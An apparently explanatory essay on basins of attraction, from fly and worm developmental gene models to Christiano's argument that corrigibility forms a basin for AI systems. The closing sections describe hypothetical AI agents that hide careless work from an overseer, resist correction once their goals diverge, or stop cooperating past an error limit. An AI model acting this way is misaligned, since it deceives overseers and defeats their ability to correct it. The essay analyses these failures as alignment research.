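Bicoid stays constant over time in this model, so it is a condition, like $\sigma$ in the one-gene switch, and not part of the state. Steady borders under different Bicoid gradients show that the pattern tolerates changed conditions. A companion paper by Manu and colleagues, *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm* (2009), takes up the separate question of whether a nucleus reaches the same end after a change in its gap-protein levels.

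They simplified the problem by ignoring the drift of proteins between nuclei, which turns each nucleus into a separate system of four proteins. At the start only the mother's Hunchback is present, so each basin becomes a range of starting Hunchback levels. In the front part of the region, up to 53% of the way along the egg, nuclei get close to an attractor by gastrulation, when the embryo begins to fold into layers. Here are four of them, with Hunchback in the model's units:

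| Position along egg | Hunchback at start | Nearest basin boundary | Gap genes on at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 53.6 | 52.1 | hunchback, giant |
| 45% | 39.1 | 37.5 | hunchback |
| 47% | 32.7 | 34.2 | Krüppel |
| 51% | 23.4 | 38.3 | Krüppel |

The hunchback border lies between 45% and 47%, where the starting level crosses from one basin into another. Within a basin, differences between starting states shrink. In the nucleus at 37%, for example, a block of starting states with Hunchback from 52 to 100 and Giant from 0 to 60 shrank about twentyfold per protein by gastrulation.

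Some of these nuclei start very near a boundary between basins. That is unavoidable next to a border, but the nucleus at 37% is in the middle of a band of giant expression. Its Hunchback level could nearly double without harm, but a 3% fall would put it in the wrong basin. Ignoring the exchange between neighbouring nuclei may exaggerate this danger. But the steady borders in the 88 runs don't show that the nucleus is safe, because those runs varied only Bicoid.

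At 53% of the embryo's length, the attractor with only Krüppel on disappears in a bifurcation. The nuclei behind that point all start in one basin, and at gastrulation they are still far from its attractor. Variation in each protein still shrinks about tenfold, because the nuclei converge on a common path, which Waddington called homeorhesis and which is worked out here for four real genes. The path runs through states with Krüppel on, then knirps, then giant, and a nucleus's starting level of Hunchback determines how far along it the nucleus is by gastrulation. This mechanism also tolerates more variation. At the centres of the three bands, starting Hunchback could range from 85% to 150% of its average without making the final levels more variable than in real embryos.

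*A damped oscillator imposes temporal order on posterior gap gene expression* later described these rear nuclei as following spirals, like a swing gradually coming to rest. It also examined how such spirals could canalize the pattern.

If normal cell states are attractors, much larger disturbances should produce those states in the wrong places rather than new intermediate states. *A gene expression atlas of a bicoid-depleted Drosophila embryo reveals early canalization* supports this prediction. In embryos missing most of their Bicoid, every combination of gap genes that appeared also occurs in normal embryos.

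### One parameter set in 200

The pair-rule genes set up a pattern that repeats every four cells along the embryo: one cell expressing wingless, one next to it expressing engrailed, and two expressing neither. The segment polarity genes must maintain this pattern and add to it. For instance, the engrailed cells must switch on hedgehog, whose protein signals to their neighbours.

In 2000 George von Dassow and colleagues published a model of this network with about 50 parameters, such as how long proteins last and how strongly one gene acts on another. Hardly any of the real values were known, so they drew values at random, mostly from ranges spanning several orders of magnitude. Their first version never produced the right pattern. After they added two plausible interactions, 1,192 of 240,000 random sets produced it, or one in 201.

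One working set in 200 is a high rate for so many parameters. It is about what we would get if each of 50 parameters independently had a 90% chance of taking an acceptable value.

Like Li and colleagues' rewiring of the yeast network, this test changed the parameters. Every parameter set started from the same state, so the test does not show whether the pattern recovers from a disturbance.

The share of parameter sets that work also doesn't fully measure tolerance, because the shape of the working region matters as well as its volume. Dayarian, Chaves and colleagues (2009) showed this with the same network in *Shape, Size, and Robustness*. A parameter set can be in a large region and still be close to an edge, just as a state can be close to the edge of a large basin.

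### Eight starting states in a million

*The topology of the regulatory interactions predicts the expression pattern* (Albert and Othmer, 2003) removes the parameters. Like Kauffman's networks, its model has on/off quantities that all update at once, but its rules come from known interactions between the genes. For example, the engrailed gene switches on in a cell if a neighbour has Wingless protein and the cell itself lacks the protein Sloppy-paired. Each repeating unit of four cells has 56 quantities that can change, giving $2^{56}$ possible states, about $7 \times 10^{16}$.

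They found six stable patterns. One is the normal pattern, and two others match known abnormal embryos, one with no stripes and one with stripes that are too broad. Nobody had observed the other three.

From the embryo's usual starting state, the model settles into the normal pattern in six steps. But Albert and Othmer estimated that only 8 in a million possible starting states lead to that pattern, while about 90% lead to broad stripes. For the yeast cell cycle, 86% of starting states lead to the resting state. The fly's body plan therefore looks very fragile when measured by basin stability under random starting states.

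Subramanian and Gadgil (2009), in *Robustness of the Drosophila segment polarity network to transient perturbations*, tried smaller disturbances. They let the model reach the normal pattern, then flipped one quantity for one step. The pattern came back for 39 of the 56 quantities. Two more flips led to a harmless variant, one added an extra patch of wingless, and the other 14 led to broad stripes. The pattern therefore recovers from about 70% of single flips, but, as in yeast, one flip can be enough to move the model out of the basin.

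They also flipped all 39 of the tolerated quantities at once, and the pattern still came back because they had left the sensitive quantities unchanged. This disturbance was 39 times the size of the smallest one that prevents recovery.

These results explain why the basin takes up such a small share of all states. If the model tolerated every combination of errors in those 39 quantities, the basin would hold $2^{39}$ states, or $5.5 \times 10^{11}$, which is close to Albert and Othmer's estimate of $6 \times 10^{11}$. The model tolerates almost no errors in the other 17 quantities, and the chance that a random state gets all of them right is one in $2^{17}$, or about 8 in a million.

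### Why a small basin can be enough

The pair-rule genes start the embryo in or near the basin, never in a random state. Development is reliable as long as the basin covers the errors that actually occur from that starting point.

Albert and Othmer argue that it mostly does. Starting wingless, engrailed or hedgehog in too many cells would require several pair-rule genes to go wrong together, whereas a gene could easily start late or not at all. Missing activity does little harm in the model, which reaches the normal pattern even if only two genes are on at the start, wingless in its usual cell and patched (a gene for a receptor) in one other, because the network then switches on the rest.

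Subramanian and Gadgil's results support this. Of the 14 single flips that led to broad stripes, 13 switched on something that should have been off. Switching off wingless or engrailed where it should be on did damage only if the gene stayed off for four steps or more.

The weak point in this argument is its estimate of how often each kind of error occurs. Albert and Othmer infer this from how pair-rule genes work and have no count of errors in real embryos. The boundary does seem real. When experimenters use heat to force hedgehog on in every cell, embryos develop the broad stripes the model predicts.

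A basin can also look adequate because a model leaves out a disturbance. Real genes do not all update at the same time. *Robustness and fragility of Boolean models for genetic regulatory networks* let the quantities update in random order, and the same starting state could then lead to different patterns. Subramanian and Gadgil report that when proteins updated before messenger RNAs and the order was otherwise random, the normal start gave the normal pattern in just over 87% of runs and broad stripes in the rest. Development that failed one time in eight would be very unreliable, so either real timing is less random than the model's or the real network has safeguards that the model lacks.

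A larger disturbance can also do less harm than a smaller one. Subramanian and Gadgil simulated a heat shock by stopping most protein production. When they stopped it throughout the embryo for more than two steps, the model recovered to the harmless variant. A shock of one or two steps ruined the pattern, and so did one confined to a single four-cell unit. Basin width therefore depends on where a disturbance occurs and how long it lasts, as well as its size.

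### Is it the pattern that is stable, or the cells?

*Topology and Robustness in the Drosophila Segment Polarity Network* (Ingolia, 2004) gives a simpler explanation for von Dassow and colleagues' result than the network as a whole recognizing and repairing a damaged pattern. The starting pattern already has wingless and engrailed in the right cells, so it survives if every cell keeps its initial state. The two interactions that von Dassow and colleagues had to add make this possible by completing two feedback loops, one that lets wingless sustain itself and one in which engrailed and another gene repress each other, much like GATA1 and PU.1.

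Ingolia wrote down four inequalities that the parameters must satisfy for both loops to have separate on and off states. One requires a cell expressing wingless to retain enough Wingless protein to keep its own gene on. Another requires that too little protein leak out to switch on wingless in neighboring cells. Only 8.2% of random parameter sets satisfied all four, but these included more than 90% of the sets that produced the right pattern. *A Calculus of Purpose*, a commentary on the work, compares this on-off behavior to digital electronics, which resists noise because each component has just two stable states.

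The one-in-200 figure still holds after this criticism, but most of the robustness it measures is memory in single cells. A cell with such memory keeps a wrong state as well as a right one, so the model corrects errors much less than its tolerance of random parameters might suggest. Albert and Othmer's version does include some repair between cells, since cells expressing wingless can restart engrailed in their neighbors. But it also depends on the initial stripe of wingless, and without that stripe, all the stripes disappear.

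Ingolia also found that most of the parameter sets that satisfied the inequalities still failed. They could maintain the right pattern, but from von Dassow and colleagues' starting state the model reached a different one. That starting state left out two genes, patched and cubitus interruptus, which are already active in real embryos by then. When Ingolia added them without changing any parameters, the number of successful sets rose sixfold, and 41% of the sets that satisfied the inequalities now worked, because more of them started in the right basin. The share of working sets therefore depends on both whether the right attractor exists and whether the embryo starts in its basin.

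Von Dassow and colleagues' model had a different problem with growth. When cells divide, each stripe doubles in width, and the extra cells have to switch off to keep it narrow. In real embryos, wingless cells need a signal from neighboring hedgehog cells, so daughter cells born away from the boundary lose wingless. In the model, wingless sustains itself without that signal, so both daughters keep it and the stripe widens with every division. Ingolia found no parameter set that kept the stripes narrow, because the individual cells were too stable.

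Ingolia then revised the model so that wingless depends on hedgehog and engrailed represses sloppy-paired instead of the original target gene, a change supported by newer evidence. This version produced the original pattern with 9.6% of random parameter sets, and 1.7% also restored narrow stripes after a division. Nearly all of the 9.6% could maintain narrow stripes in the enlarged tissue if the stripes were narrow at the start. Most failed to restore them because cell division had left the tissue outside the basin for narrow stripes.

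## The worm's vulva: fitting a Waddington landscape to data

Models that follow individual genes, like those of the fly embryo, soon have more unknown parameters than experiments can measure. The physicists Francis Corson and Eric Siggia tried leaving the genes out. They started with a landscape that had the right number of valleys, then worked out its shape from experimental results. Their test case was the vulva of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the organ through which it mates and lays eggs.

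### Six cells and two signals

The vulva develops from a row of six precursor cells. According to *The Signaling Network Controlling C. elegans Vulval Cell Fate Patterning*, any of the six can take any of three fates. A primary cell produces the inner part of the vulva, a secondary cell produces the outer part, and a tertiary cell joins the skin. The frontmost cell drops out early in half of all worms, so Corson and Siggia ignored it. In a normal worm the other five always become tertiary, secondary, primary, secondary and tertiary, in that order.

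Two signals produce this pattern. The anchor cell, which sits next to the middle precursor, releases epidermal growth factor (EGF), and more distant precursors receive less of it. EGF pushes the middle cell towards the primary fate. As it takes on this fate, the middle cell starts to activate Notch, a receptor on its neighbours, and Notch pushes them towards the secondary fate.

Worms can live without a vulva, because their eggs hatch inside them. Researchers can therefore breed mutants in which the pattern fails and count how often each cell takes each fate.

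### A point on a tilting plane

Corson and Siggia (2012), in *Geometry, epistasis, and developmental patterning*, describe the state of each cell by two numbers, $\mathbf r = (x, y)$. Neither number stands for a gene. The rule of change is

$$\frac{d\mathbf r}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[S\big(\mathbf f(\mathbf r) + \mathbf m\big) - \mathbf r\Big] + \text{noise}, \qquad \mathbf f = (2x - 2xy,\; 2y + y^2 - x^2)$$

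Here $\tau$ sets the time scale, and $S$ keeps an arrow's direction but shortens its length $L$ to $\tanh L$, so cells can't move arbitrarily far away. Without the term $\mathbf m$, the plane has three attractors at the corners of an equilateral triangle, one for each fate. The centre of the triangle repels cells in every direction. A ridge separates each pair of basins, and its lowest point is a saddle. Cells on the ridge move towards the saddle, and cells slightly to either side of the ridge move into the basin on that side.

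The signals enter through $\mathbf m$, which tilts the plane:

$$\mathbf m = \mathbf m_0 + l_1 \mathbf m_1 + l_2 \mathbf m_2$$

The constant $\mathbf m_0$ favours the tertiary fate. The arrow $\mathbf m_1$ points roughly towards the primary attractor and $\mathbf m_2$ roughly towards the secondary one. Here $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the strengths of EGF and Notch signalling.

In normal development, all five cells start at the same point in the tertiary basin. The middle cell receives EGF at full strength. Half that strength would eliminate the secondary and tertiary attractors, so the cell moves toward the primary fate. When it crosses a certain line in the plane, it starts sending the Notch signal, which leaves its two neighbours with only the secondary attractor. The outer cells receive little of either signal and stay where they are. When the cells stop responding to signals, all three attractors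 return, and each cell moves to the one whose basin it is in.

### Choosing the landscape and fitting it

The three basins could lie in a line, with the secondary basin in the middle, or each could border the other two. Corson and Siggia decided between these arrangements using an earlier experiment, in which researchers destroyed the anchor cell at different times, cutting off the EGF. The table gives the fate of the middle cell. Times are approximate and run from 0, when the cells begin to respond to signals, to 1, when they stop.

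| Time of destruction | Primary (%) | Secondary (%) | Tertiary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.32 | 18 | 19 | 64 |
| 0.44 | 31 | 37 | 32 |
| 0.56 | 53 | 48 | 0 |
| 0.68 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 93 | 7 | 0 |

When cells received EGF for longer, the primary and secondary fates appeared together in about equal numbers, so each basin must border the other two. If the basins lay in a line, longer exposure would first have made most cells secondary and only later primary.

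The 2012 model had nine fitted parameters, plus a signal strength for each mutant. Corson and Siggia fitted them to 40 measurements from worms with variable outcomes. These worms are the most informative because their cells end up near a boundary and so show where it is. A mutant that always develops normally shows only that its cells stay somewhere inside the right basins.

In *Gene-free methodology for cell fate dynamics during development* (2017), Corson and Siggia refitted the model to newer data, this time with 11 parameters. The referees objected that a sufficiently complex model can fit almost anything. Corson and Siggia replied that a gene-based model of the same organ had over 40 parameters, and that each of their 11 described something the experiments could detect, such as how quickly EGF weakens with distance.

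### Predicting combined mutants

Because the signals add, the model needs no new parameters to predict the effect of combining two known mutations. The 2017 paper compared such predictions with experiments. The observed figures are for the front and rear cell of each pair.

| Notch signalling | EGF, relative to normal | Outcome | Predicted (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.4 of normal | 1.25 | Neighbours become primary | 16 ± 8 | 32 and 4 |
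| Slightly raised | 1.25 | Outer cells become secondary | 1 ± 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Slightly raised | 1.79 | Outer cells become secondary | 6 ± 5 | 5 and 7 |
| Slightly raised | 2.75 | Outer cells become secondary | 38 ± 14 | 24 and 24 |

In the last three rows, extra EGF produces more secondary cells, even though EGF pushes cells towards the primary fate. In the model, extra EGF sends the middle cell's neighbours briefly through the primary region. While there, they send the Notch signal to the outer cells, and some of those become secondary.

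The model clearly fails to match the first row, where the front and rear cells behaved very differently, because a symmetrical model can't reproduce that difference. The model also required one EGF mutant to have 28% of the normal signal, but two measurements had found 6% and 22%.

Single mutations can overstate how much disturbance the pattern tolerates. Worms develop normally when the dose of either the EGF gene or the Notch gene alone is halved, and *Optimality as a framework for understanding developmental robustness* reports that the pattern withstands a fourfold variation in EGF dose. But the 2012 model predicts that if both signals are only about half as strong as normal, many of the middle cell's neighbours will fail to become secondary. These are changes in conditions, like the altered Bicoid gradients in the fly, so they measure the tolerance of the whole process and not the width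 of a basin.

The predictions don't show that EGF and Notch signalling are independent inside the cell. Biochemists have evidence that each inhibits the other, and when Corson and Siggia added one such inhibition, the model fitted about as well. The referees noted that the model already makes the signals interact, through the function $S$ and the line at which cells start to send the Notch signal. Corson and Siggia agreed, adding that these interactions come from the shape of the landscape and need no extra parameters.

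A different landscape also fits. In *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models*, Camacho-Aguilar, Warmflash and Rand (2021) modeled the same organ with a landscape in which each cell makes two successive decisions.

### Why the same signal matters early and not late

When the anchor cell was destroyed at time 0.2, the middle cell never became primary. When the anchor cell was destroyed at 0.8, the middle cell still became primary 93% of the time, because by then it had usually crossed into the primary basin and no longer needed EGF.

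The equation also shows why a brief push has more effect early on. Without any tilt, a small displacement from the central point grows at a rate of $1/\tau$, and one near an attractor shrinks at almost exactly the same rate. The fitted value of $1/\tau$ is about 2, with the whole responsive period as the unit of time. A push on a cell near the centre could therefore grow about sevenfold by the end of the period, while the same push near an attractor would fade to about a seventh. The tilt and the limits on growth change the exact figures, but disturbances still grow near a boundary and shrink deep in a basin.

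A signal's timing can also change which fate it favours. In the 2017 paper, Corson and Siggia simulated worms with no anchor cell and slightly raised Notch activity. The cells in these worms drift towards the saddle between the tertiary and secondary basins. A pulse of EGF in the first quarter of the period moved the cells sideways across the ridge, and the flow then carried all of them to the secondary fate. The same pulse in the last quarter left 73% of them tertiary and 25% secondary.

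A late signal can still work if it is strong and lasts long enough, because it eliminates the attractor that was holding the cell. Once the responsive period is over, no amount of either signal has an effect.

The referees had doubts about these timing predictions because the anchor-cell experiments were the only timing data used in the model. *Quantitative guiding of developmental cell fate patterns using a dynamical landscape model* (Hajji, Corson and Keil, 2026) later tested the model in living worms, using mutants whose signals change with temperature, so that briefly warming or cooling the worms produced a pulse. According to CNRS's *Shaping the fate of cells using a dynamic map of development* (2026), early pulses worked much better than late ones that delivered the same total signal, as the model had predicted. By choosing the pulses, Hajji and colleagues could also control how many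 cells joined the vulva and which fates they took. These results are better evidence for the landscape than its fit to existing mutants, since a model with the wrong paths between basins could still have matched the final fates.

### The few ways a valley can split

Corson and Siggia chose their arrangement of basins from a short list they drew up for the vulva. In *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics* (2021), David Rand and colleagues worked out which arrangements are possible in general. Raju and Siggia explain that only two kinds of bifurcation are needed to turn any landscape of this type into any other with the same topology.

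In a *saddle-node bifurcation*, an attractor and a saddle meet and disappear, or appear together. This is how the one-gene switch lost its on state. In a *heteroclinic flip*, all the attractors and saddles remain, but a path that led down from a saddle to one attractor now leads to a different one. A cell that leaves its valley over the same pass then ends up in a different valley.

The even split in the model of GATA1 and PU.1, where one attractor became two at $a = 2$, is not on this list because it requires two perfectly matched genes. Any mismatch turns it into a saddle-node bifurcation, so Waddington's evenly forking valley should be rare in real cells unless something keeps the two sides equal.

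For an undecided cell with two possible fates, this leaves two basic landscapes, which *Time-keeping and decision-making in living cells* calls the "binary choice" and the "binary flip". In a binary choice, the undecided valley lies between the two outcomes and has a pass on each side. A signal that removes one of the passes, along with the undecided valley, sends the cell to that side. In a binary flip, the cell leaves by a single pass, and the path beyond it can flip from one outcome's valley to the other's.

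### Landscapes for mouse stem cells

In *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics* (2022), which Raju and Siggia describe, Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues found evidence of both kinds in mouse embryonic stem cells. They measured five marker proteins in individual cells over five days, while changing two signals, Wnt and Fgf, at different times. The cells fell into five types, plus some in transition.

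The cells first became either front neural tissue or precursors of the rear of the body. This decision was sudden, which suggested that the undecided attractor had vanished, so Sáez and colleagues fitted a binary choice landscape. The rear precursors then became either rear neural tissue or mesoderm, the source of muscle and bone. This second decision was much more random, and a binary flip landscape fitted it better. Sáez and colleagues joined the two landscapes at the rear precursor and estimated the parameters by approximate Bayesian computation, which tries many parameter values and keeps those whose simulated results resemble the data. The combined model correctly predicted the results of new combinations and timings of the signals.

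*Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models* (Fontaine, Delás and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to the precursors of the spinal cord, using the gene activity of about 40,000 mouse cells at ten time points. Its landscape includes valleys that separate and later lead to the same fate, which never happens in Waddington's drawing. The landscape predicted how cells would respond to changes in the level of a signal called Sonic hedgehog that were not used in the fit, as well as the proportions of cell types in lab-grown human tissue.

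Fontaine and colleagues identified attractors as clusters of similar cells that persisted over time and had paths leading into them. Those are reasonable signs of an attractor, but a cluster could also form where cells slow down for a while. Chang and colleagues had stronger evidence in blood precursors, because they watched displaced cells return.

### Where the picture fails

A ball on a surface rolls downhill, but most systems of equations don't describe downhill motion. For two quantities to move straight down a slope, each must affect the other's rate of change equally. The model of GATA1 and PU.1 doesn't meet this condition, so no surface has slopes that match it. In its GATA1-rich state at $a = 2.5$, a small rise in PU.1 slows the growth of GATA1 by 1.6 times the rise, while a small rise in GATA1 slows the growth of PU.1 by only 0.4 times the rise.

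Cycles are a bigger problem. A ball can't roll downhill in a loop, yet a dividing cell repeats the same sequence of states, and many cells have a daily rhythm. Vittadello and colleagues raise both points and add that a cell may spend a long time in a state that is not an attractor, as the rear nuclei of the fly embryo do. Fontaine and colleagues leave oscillating states out of their analysis.

The surface also changes during development. Guillemin and Stumpf (2020), in *Non-equilibrium statistical physics, transitory epigenetic landscapes, and cell fate decision dynamics*, describe old valleys dissolving as new ones form, and say it is unclear whether this happens smoothly. The worm model includes such changes because the signals reshape the plane, so "the basin the cell is in" has meaning only if one also says which signals are present. For example, the middle cell starts in the tertiary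 basin, which disappears when EGF arrives.

### The defenders' reply

Raju and Siggia answer the first objection with a theorem that the mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1961. For a broad class of systems, one can write the rule of change as

$$\frac{d\mathbf x}{dt} = -\,g^{-1}\,\nabla V$$

where $V$ is the height of the landscape and $g$, the metric, is a table of weights that can vary from place to place. The weights can turn a cell away from the steepest way down, but they can never send it uphill.

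This works for the GATA1 and PU.1 model. Take the height to be

$$V = \frac{a^2}{(1+x^2)(1+y^2)} + A(x) + A(y), \qquad A(u) = a\left(\arctan u - \frac{u}{1+u^2}\right)$$

and define the weight $w(u) = 2au/(1+u^2)^2$. The two original equations then become

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{1}{w(x)}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\frac{1}{w(y)}\frac{\partial V}{\partial y}$$

Both weights are positive whenever both proteins are present, so $V$ falls along every path until the cell stops changing. The unequal effects of the two genes, 1.6 and 0.4, now appear as unequal weights.

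The theorem requires that the system have separate resting points and that a small change in the equations not alter the overall arrangement of its paths. Raju and Siggia argue that we should expect this second property, structural stability, because development is robust. Cycles remain excluded, since $V$ can't keep falling around a loop. Near a single attractor, it is enough that every small disturbance dies away exponentially. One can then always construct a height that falls along all nearby paths, even if the system cycles somewhere else.

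The reply lets us keep the landscape but makes it less useful for measuring basins. If two systems have the same $V$ but different weights, their cells will follow different paths, and the boundaries between their basins can differ too. We can therefore see from the valleys which fates exist, but we need the weights to know how far a cell can be pushed before it changes fate.

### Valleys that deepen after a cell enters

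In the worm, outside signals reshape the landscape. A cell's own history could also do so, through epigenetic modifications, the chemical marks on DNA and its packaging that make a gene easier or harder to switch on. Matsushita and Kaneko (2019), in *Homeorhesis in Waddington's Landscape by Epigenetic Feedback Regulation*, model this with two quantities per gene. The activity $x_i$ of gene $i$ runs from −1 (off) to 1 (on), and $\theta_i$ is the effect of the marks on it:

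$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F\Big(\sum_j \frac{J_{ij}}{\sqrt N}\,x_j + \theta_i\Big) - x_i, \qquad \frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = v\,(a\,x_i - \theta_i)$$

The first equation describes a gene network. $N$ is the number of genes, $J_{ij}$ is the effect of gene $j$ on gene $i$, and $F$ is a steep curve that turns gene $i$ on when its total input is positive and off when it is negative. In the second equation, the marks slowly follow the gene's activity at speed $v$. They make a gene that is on easier to keep on and a gene that is off harder to switch on, and $a$ is the strength of this feedback.

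Suppose a gene has just switched on, and the other genes supply an input of 0.1 in its favour. At first, any opposing input above 0.1 will switch it off. While the gene stays on, $\theta$ rises as $a(1 - e^{-vt})$. With $a = 1$ and $v = 0.0006$, the opposing input needed to switch it off reaches 0.6 after about 1,150 units of time, where one unit is roughly how long gene activity takes to respond. It eventually reaches 1.1, eleven times its starting value, even though the gene network hasn't changed.

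This feedback deepens whichever valley the cell is in. When it is strong enough, every combination of on and off genes can become an attractor, so a network of ten genes can have 1,024 of them. What a cell becomes then depends on how fast the marks form. If they form very quickly, they fix each cell close to its starting state, including any errors in that state. If they form very slowly, the cell settles into one of the network's original attractors before the marks begin to act on it.

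In about 80% of Matsushita and Kaneko's random ten-gene networks, faster marking produced more final states. In the other 20%, at intermediate speeds, cells from different starting states first converged and then separated into a few fates. These networks reproduced Waddington's successive branching and his homeorhesis, and they kept the proportions of cell types steady.

In *Evolution of robust cell differentiation mechanisms under epigenetic feedback*, Plugers and Kaneko (2025) evolved networks by selection instead of taking them at random. Each network had 40 genes and controlled 64 cells that began identical and differed only through noise. They scored each network by how many cell types it produced, kept the best quarter, mutated them and repeated this for up to 2,000 generations. Many of the networks eventually produced more than 12 of the 16 possible types.

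They did so in three ways. In some networks, cells quickly fell into one of several existing attractors. In others, each cell settled into an attractor that then drifted under the influence of noise and the marks, carrying cells into diverging channels. In a third group, gene activity fluctuated chaotically at first, then settled into regular cycles and finally into fixed states as the marks built up. Plugers and Kaneko found the drifting and the chaotic networks robust, and judged that both matched Waddington's landscape well.

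The chaotic networks partly answer the objection about cycles, because their cells begin without a resting state and acquire one as they develop. It is uncertain whether real cells do this. Plugers and Kaneko note that experiments have not consistently found the oscillations that earlier models of this kind relied on, and they regard the drifting networks, which don't need oscillations, as especially significant.

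## Christiano's argument that corrigibility has a basin of attraction

Natural selection can explain why embryos have basins of attraction, since embryos that failed to return to normal development left fewer descendants. An AI system's goals haven't gone through this selection, so something else would have to correct them after an error. Paul Christiano proposed in *Corrigibility* (2017) that the AI itself could do this, because a corrigible AI wants its overseer to find and fix its mistakes.

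Christiano uses the word "corrigible" broadly, and accepting an off switch is only a small part of what he means. A corrigible AI also helps people check whether they built it correctly, keeps them informed about what it is doing, leaves them in control, and makes sure that later AI systems do the same.

### Why an error would shrink

Most agents with a goal would want their successors, whether new systems or altered versions of themselves, to share it, because a successor with other goals would do less to achieve it. So if training leaves an agent with a slightly distorted version of what its developers wanted, the agent will pass the distortion on, and each imperfect copy can add to it.

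A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It may be partly wrong about what those are, but even a rough idea of them is enough to know that the overseer would want the agent to understand them more accurately. The agent therefore tries to build a successor that understands them better, and that successor has the same reason to improve further.

Suppose an AI research assistant prioritizes speed far above accuracy, and its overseer doesn't. If speed is the assistant's own goal, a complaint about careless work gives it a reason to hide the carelessness. If its goal is to do what the overseer wants, the complaint is evidence that it has misjudged what the overseer wants, and it will help make the next version more careful.

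Christiano concludes that a neighbourhood of imperfect preferences leads to the same basin of attraction. Developers would only have to get close enough for the agent to be corrigible, and would not have to build one that shares humanity's values exactly.

This works only if an agent can be right about wanting correction while it is wrong about much else. Christiano thinks that is plausible, because an agent doesn't need a detailed model of a person to predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to turn off, or that people dislike being lied to. Suppose an agent predicts how happy the overseer would be with each possible action and picks the one with the highest prediction. If the whole point of an action is to mislead the overseer, the agent should easily predict that the overseer would object. Predicting the objection should be easier than inventing the deception, and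 a smarter agent should predict it better.

Christiano limits this claim mostly to situations like those in training. For other situations, he proposes adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on those inputs.

Some agents that accept correction are outside the basin. An agent might have its own long-term goals, very close to the overseer's, and accept correction only because that serves those goals. Once it notices a slight difference between its goals and the overseer's, it has a reason to resist. Christiano's argument is about agents that follow the overseer's short-term preferences, which include a preference that the agent remain correctable. Such an agent turns off because the overseer wants it off. The two kinds of agent could behave identically for years, so we can't tell from good behaviour alone whether an agent is in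 the basin.

### State, rule, disturbance and width

The state in this argument is the agent's preferences, including its idea of what the overseer wants, and the rule of change is redesign by the agent and the overseer together. The argument therefore differs from a claim about how a neural network's weights change under training. If a stranger fine-tunes a corrigible model to be harmful, the training algorithm changes the weights without the model's participation, and Christiano's argument doesn't imply that they will move back.

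The disturbances are mistakes in building each successor. Christiano also considers a gradual drift of values when developers combine many copies of an AI into a more capable system. A corrigible system would keep trying to correct that drift unless it became large enough to destroy the system's corrigibility.

Christiano compares a series of AI systems designing one another to a walk along the bottom of a ravine, where someone who takes a small step to the side comes back down. On the usual view, it is more like walking along a balance beam, where any step could end in a fall. Christiano doesn't estimate how wide the basin is.

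Christiano acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly take it out of the basin, so the basin is not wide in every direction. The task is to design agents whose *likely* successors differ from them only in the safe directions. The fly embryo similarly gets by with a tiny basin because its likely errors keep it inside. Biologists know how the fly's earlier genes tend to fail, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI might miscopy its own goals.

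If the argument holds, engineers can stop worrying about the build-up of tiny errors and concentrate on single failures large enough to break corrigibility. That would make the problem much more manageable, because engineers can hope to count such failures and make them rarer. But Christiano describes the reasoning as "not at all formal", and he doesn't specify how fast correction has to be.

### A toy calculation

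The numbers here are an illustration and don't estimate anything about real systems. Let $d$ be the distance between what the agent aims at and what the overseer wants. Each redesign removes a share $c$ of the existing error and adds a new error $e$. Once $d$ reaches a limit $R$, the agent no longer cooperates and correction stops:

$$d_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (1-c)\,d_t + e & \text{if } d_t < R \\ d_t + e & \text{if } d_t \ge R \end{cases}$$

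One participant in the debate over Christiano's argument used the example of a distant space probe to show why there would be such a limit. Engineers can reprogram the probe by radio and can even change the programming language it accepts. But if they upload instructions that stop it from responding to the radio, they can't repair it, because the repair would also have to be sent by radio.

With $e = 0.1$ and $R = 0.3$, an agent that starts with an error of 0.1 develops like this:

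| Redesigns | Half of error corrected ($c = 0.5$) | A fifth corrected ($c = 0.2$) | No correction ($c = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.244 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.194 | 0.336 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.197 | 0.436 | 0.600 |

When each redesign corrects half of the error, any starting error below 0.3 settles at the attractor, 0.2. When each redesign corrects a fifth, the error passes the limit at the fourth redesign and then grows without end. A better start would not have prevented this, because an agent that started with no error would have an error of 0.1 after one redesign and then follow the same path.

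Correction and new error balance at $d = e/c$, so there is an attractor only if $e/c$ is less than $R$. With these numbers, $c$ has to be above one third. Christiano's premise that the agent wants its errors reduced implies that $c$ is positive, but there is a basin only if $c$ is large enough compared with the errors each redesign adds. If $c$ falls slowly from 0.5 to one third, the attractor rises from 0.2 to 0.3, where it disappears. As with the one-gene switch, restoring $c$ later doesn't help an agent that has already passed the limit.

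The failing case would also look reassuring for a while. Its error grows by less each time (0.08, then 0.064, 0.051 and 0.041), so someone tracking it might expect it to level off. It would have levelled off at 0.5, but the agent stops cooperating when its error reaches 0.3.

Even the successful agent keeps an error of 0.2. Christiano makes the stronger claim that corrigible agents become more corrigible and better aligned over time. In the toy model, an agent that has settled improves further only if later redesigns add smaller errors or correct a larger share of the existing error. Smarter systems might do both, but they might also make larger changes to themselves, which would increase $e$.

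Real errors would vary in size and direction. Suppose each redesign again corrects half of the existing error but adds a random new error, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The total error then passes 0.3 in either direction about once every hundred redesigns. If the standard deviation is halved, that happens about once every five million redesigns. So we could treat failures as rare, separate events in the second case but hardly in the first, although correction is equally strong in both.

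### Does having more dimensions make a basin less likely?

In 2020 the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a broad basin is less likely because an agent's preferences can go wrong along many dimensions, perhaps a million. For corrigibility to be an attractor, an agent that drifts away along any of these dimensions has to be pulled back. The more dimensions there are, the less likely it is that this holds for all of them.

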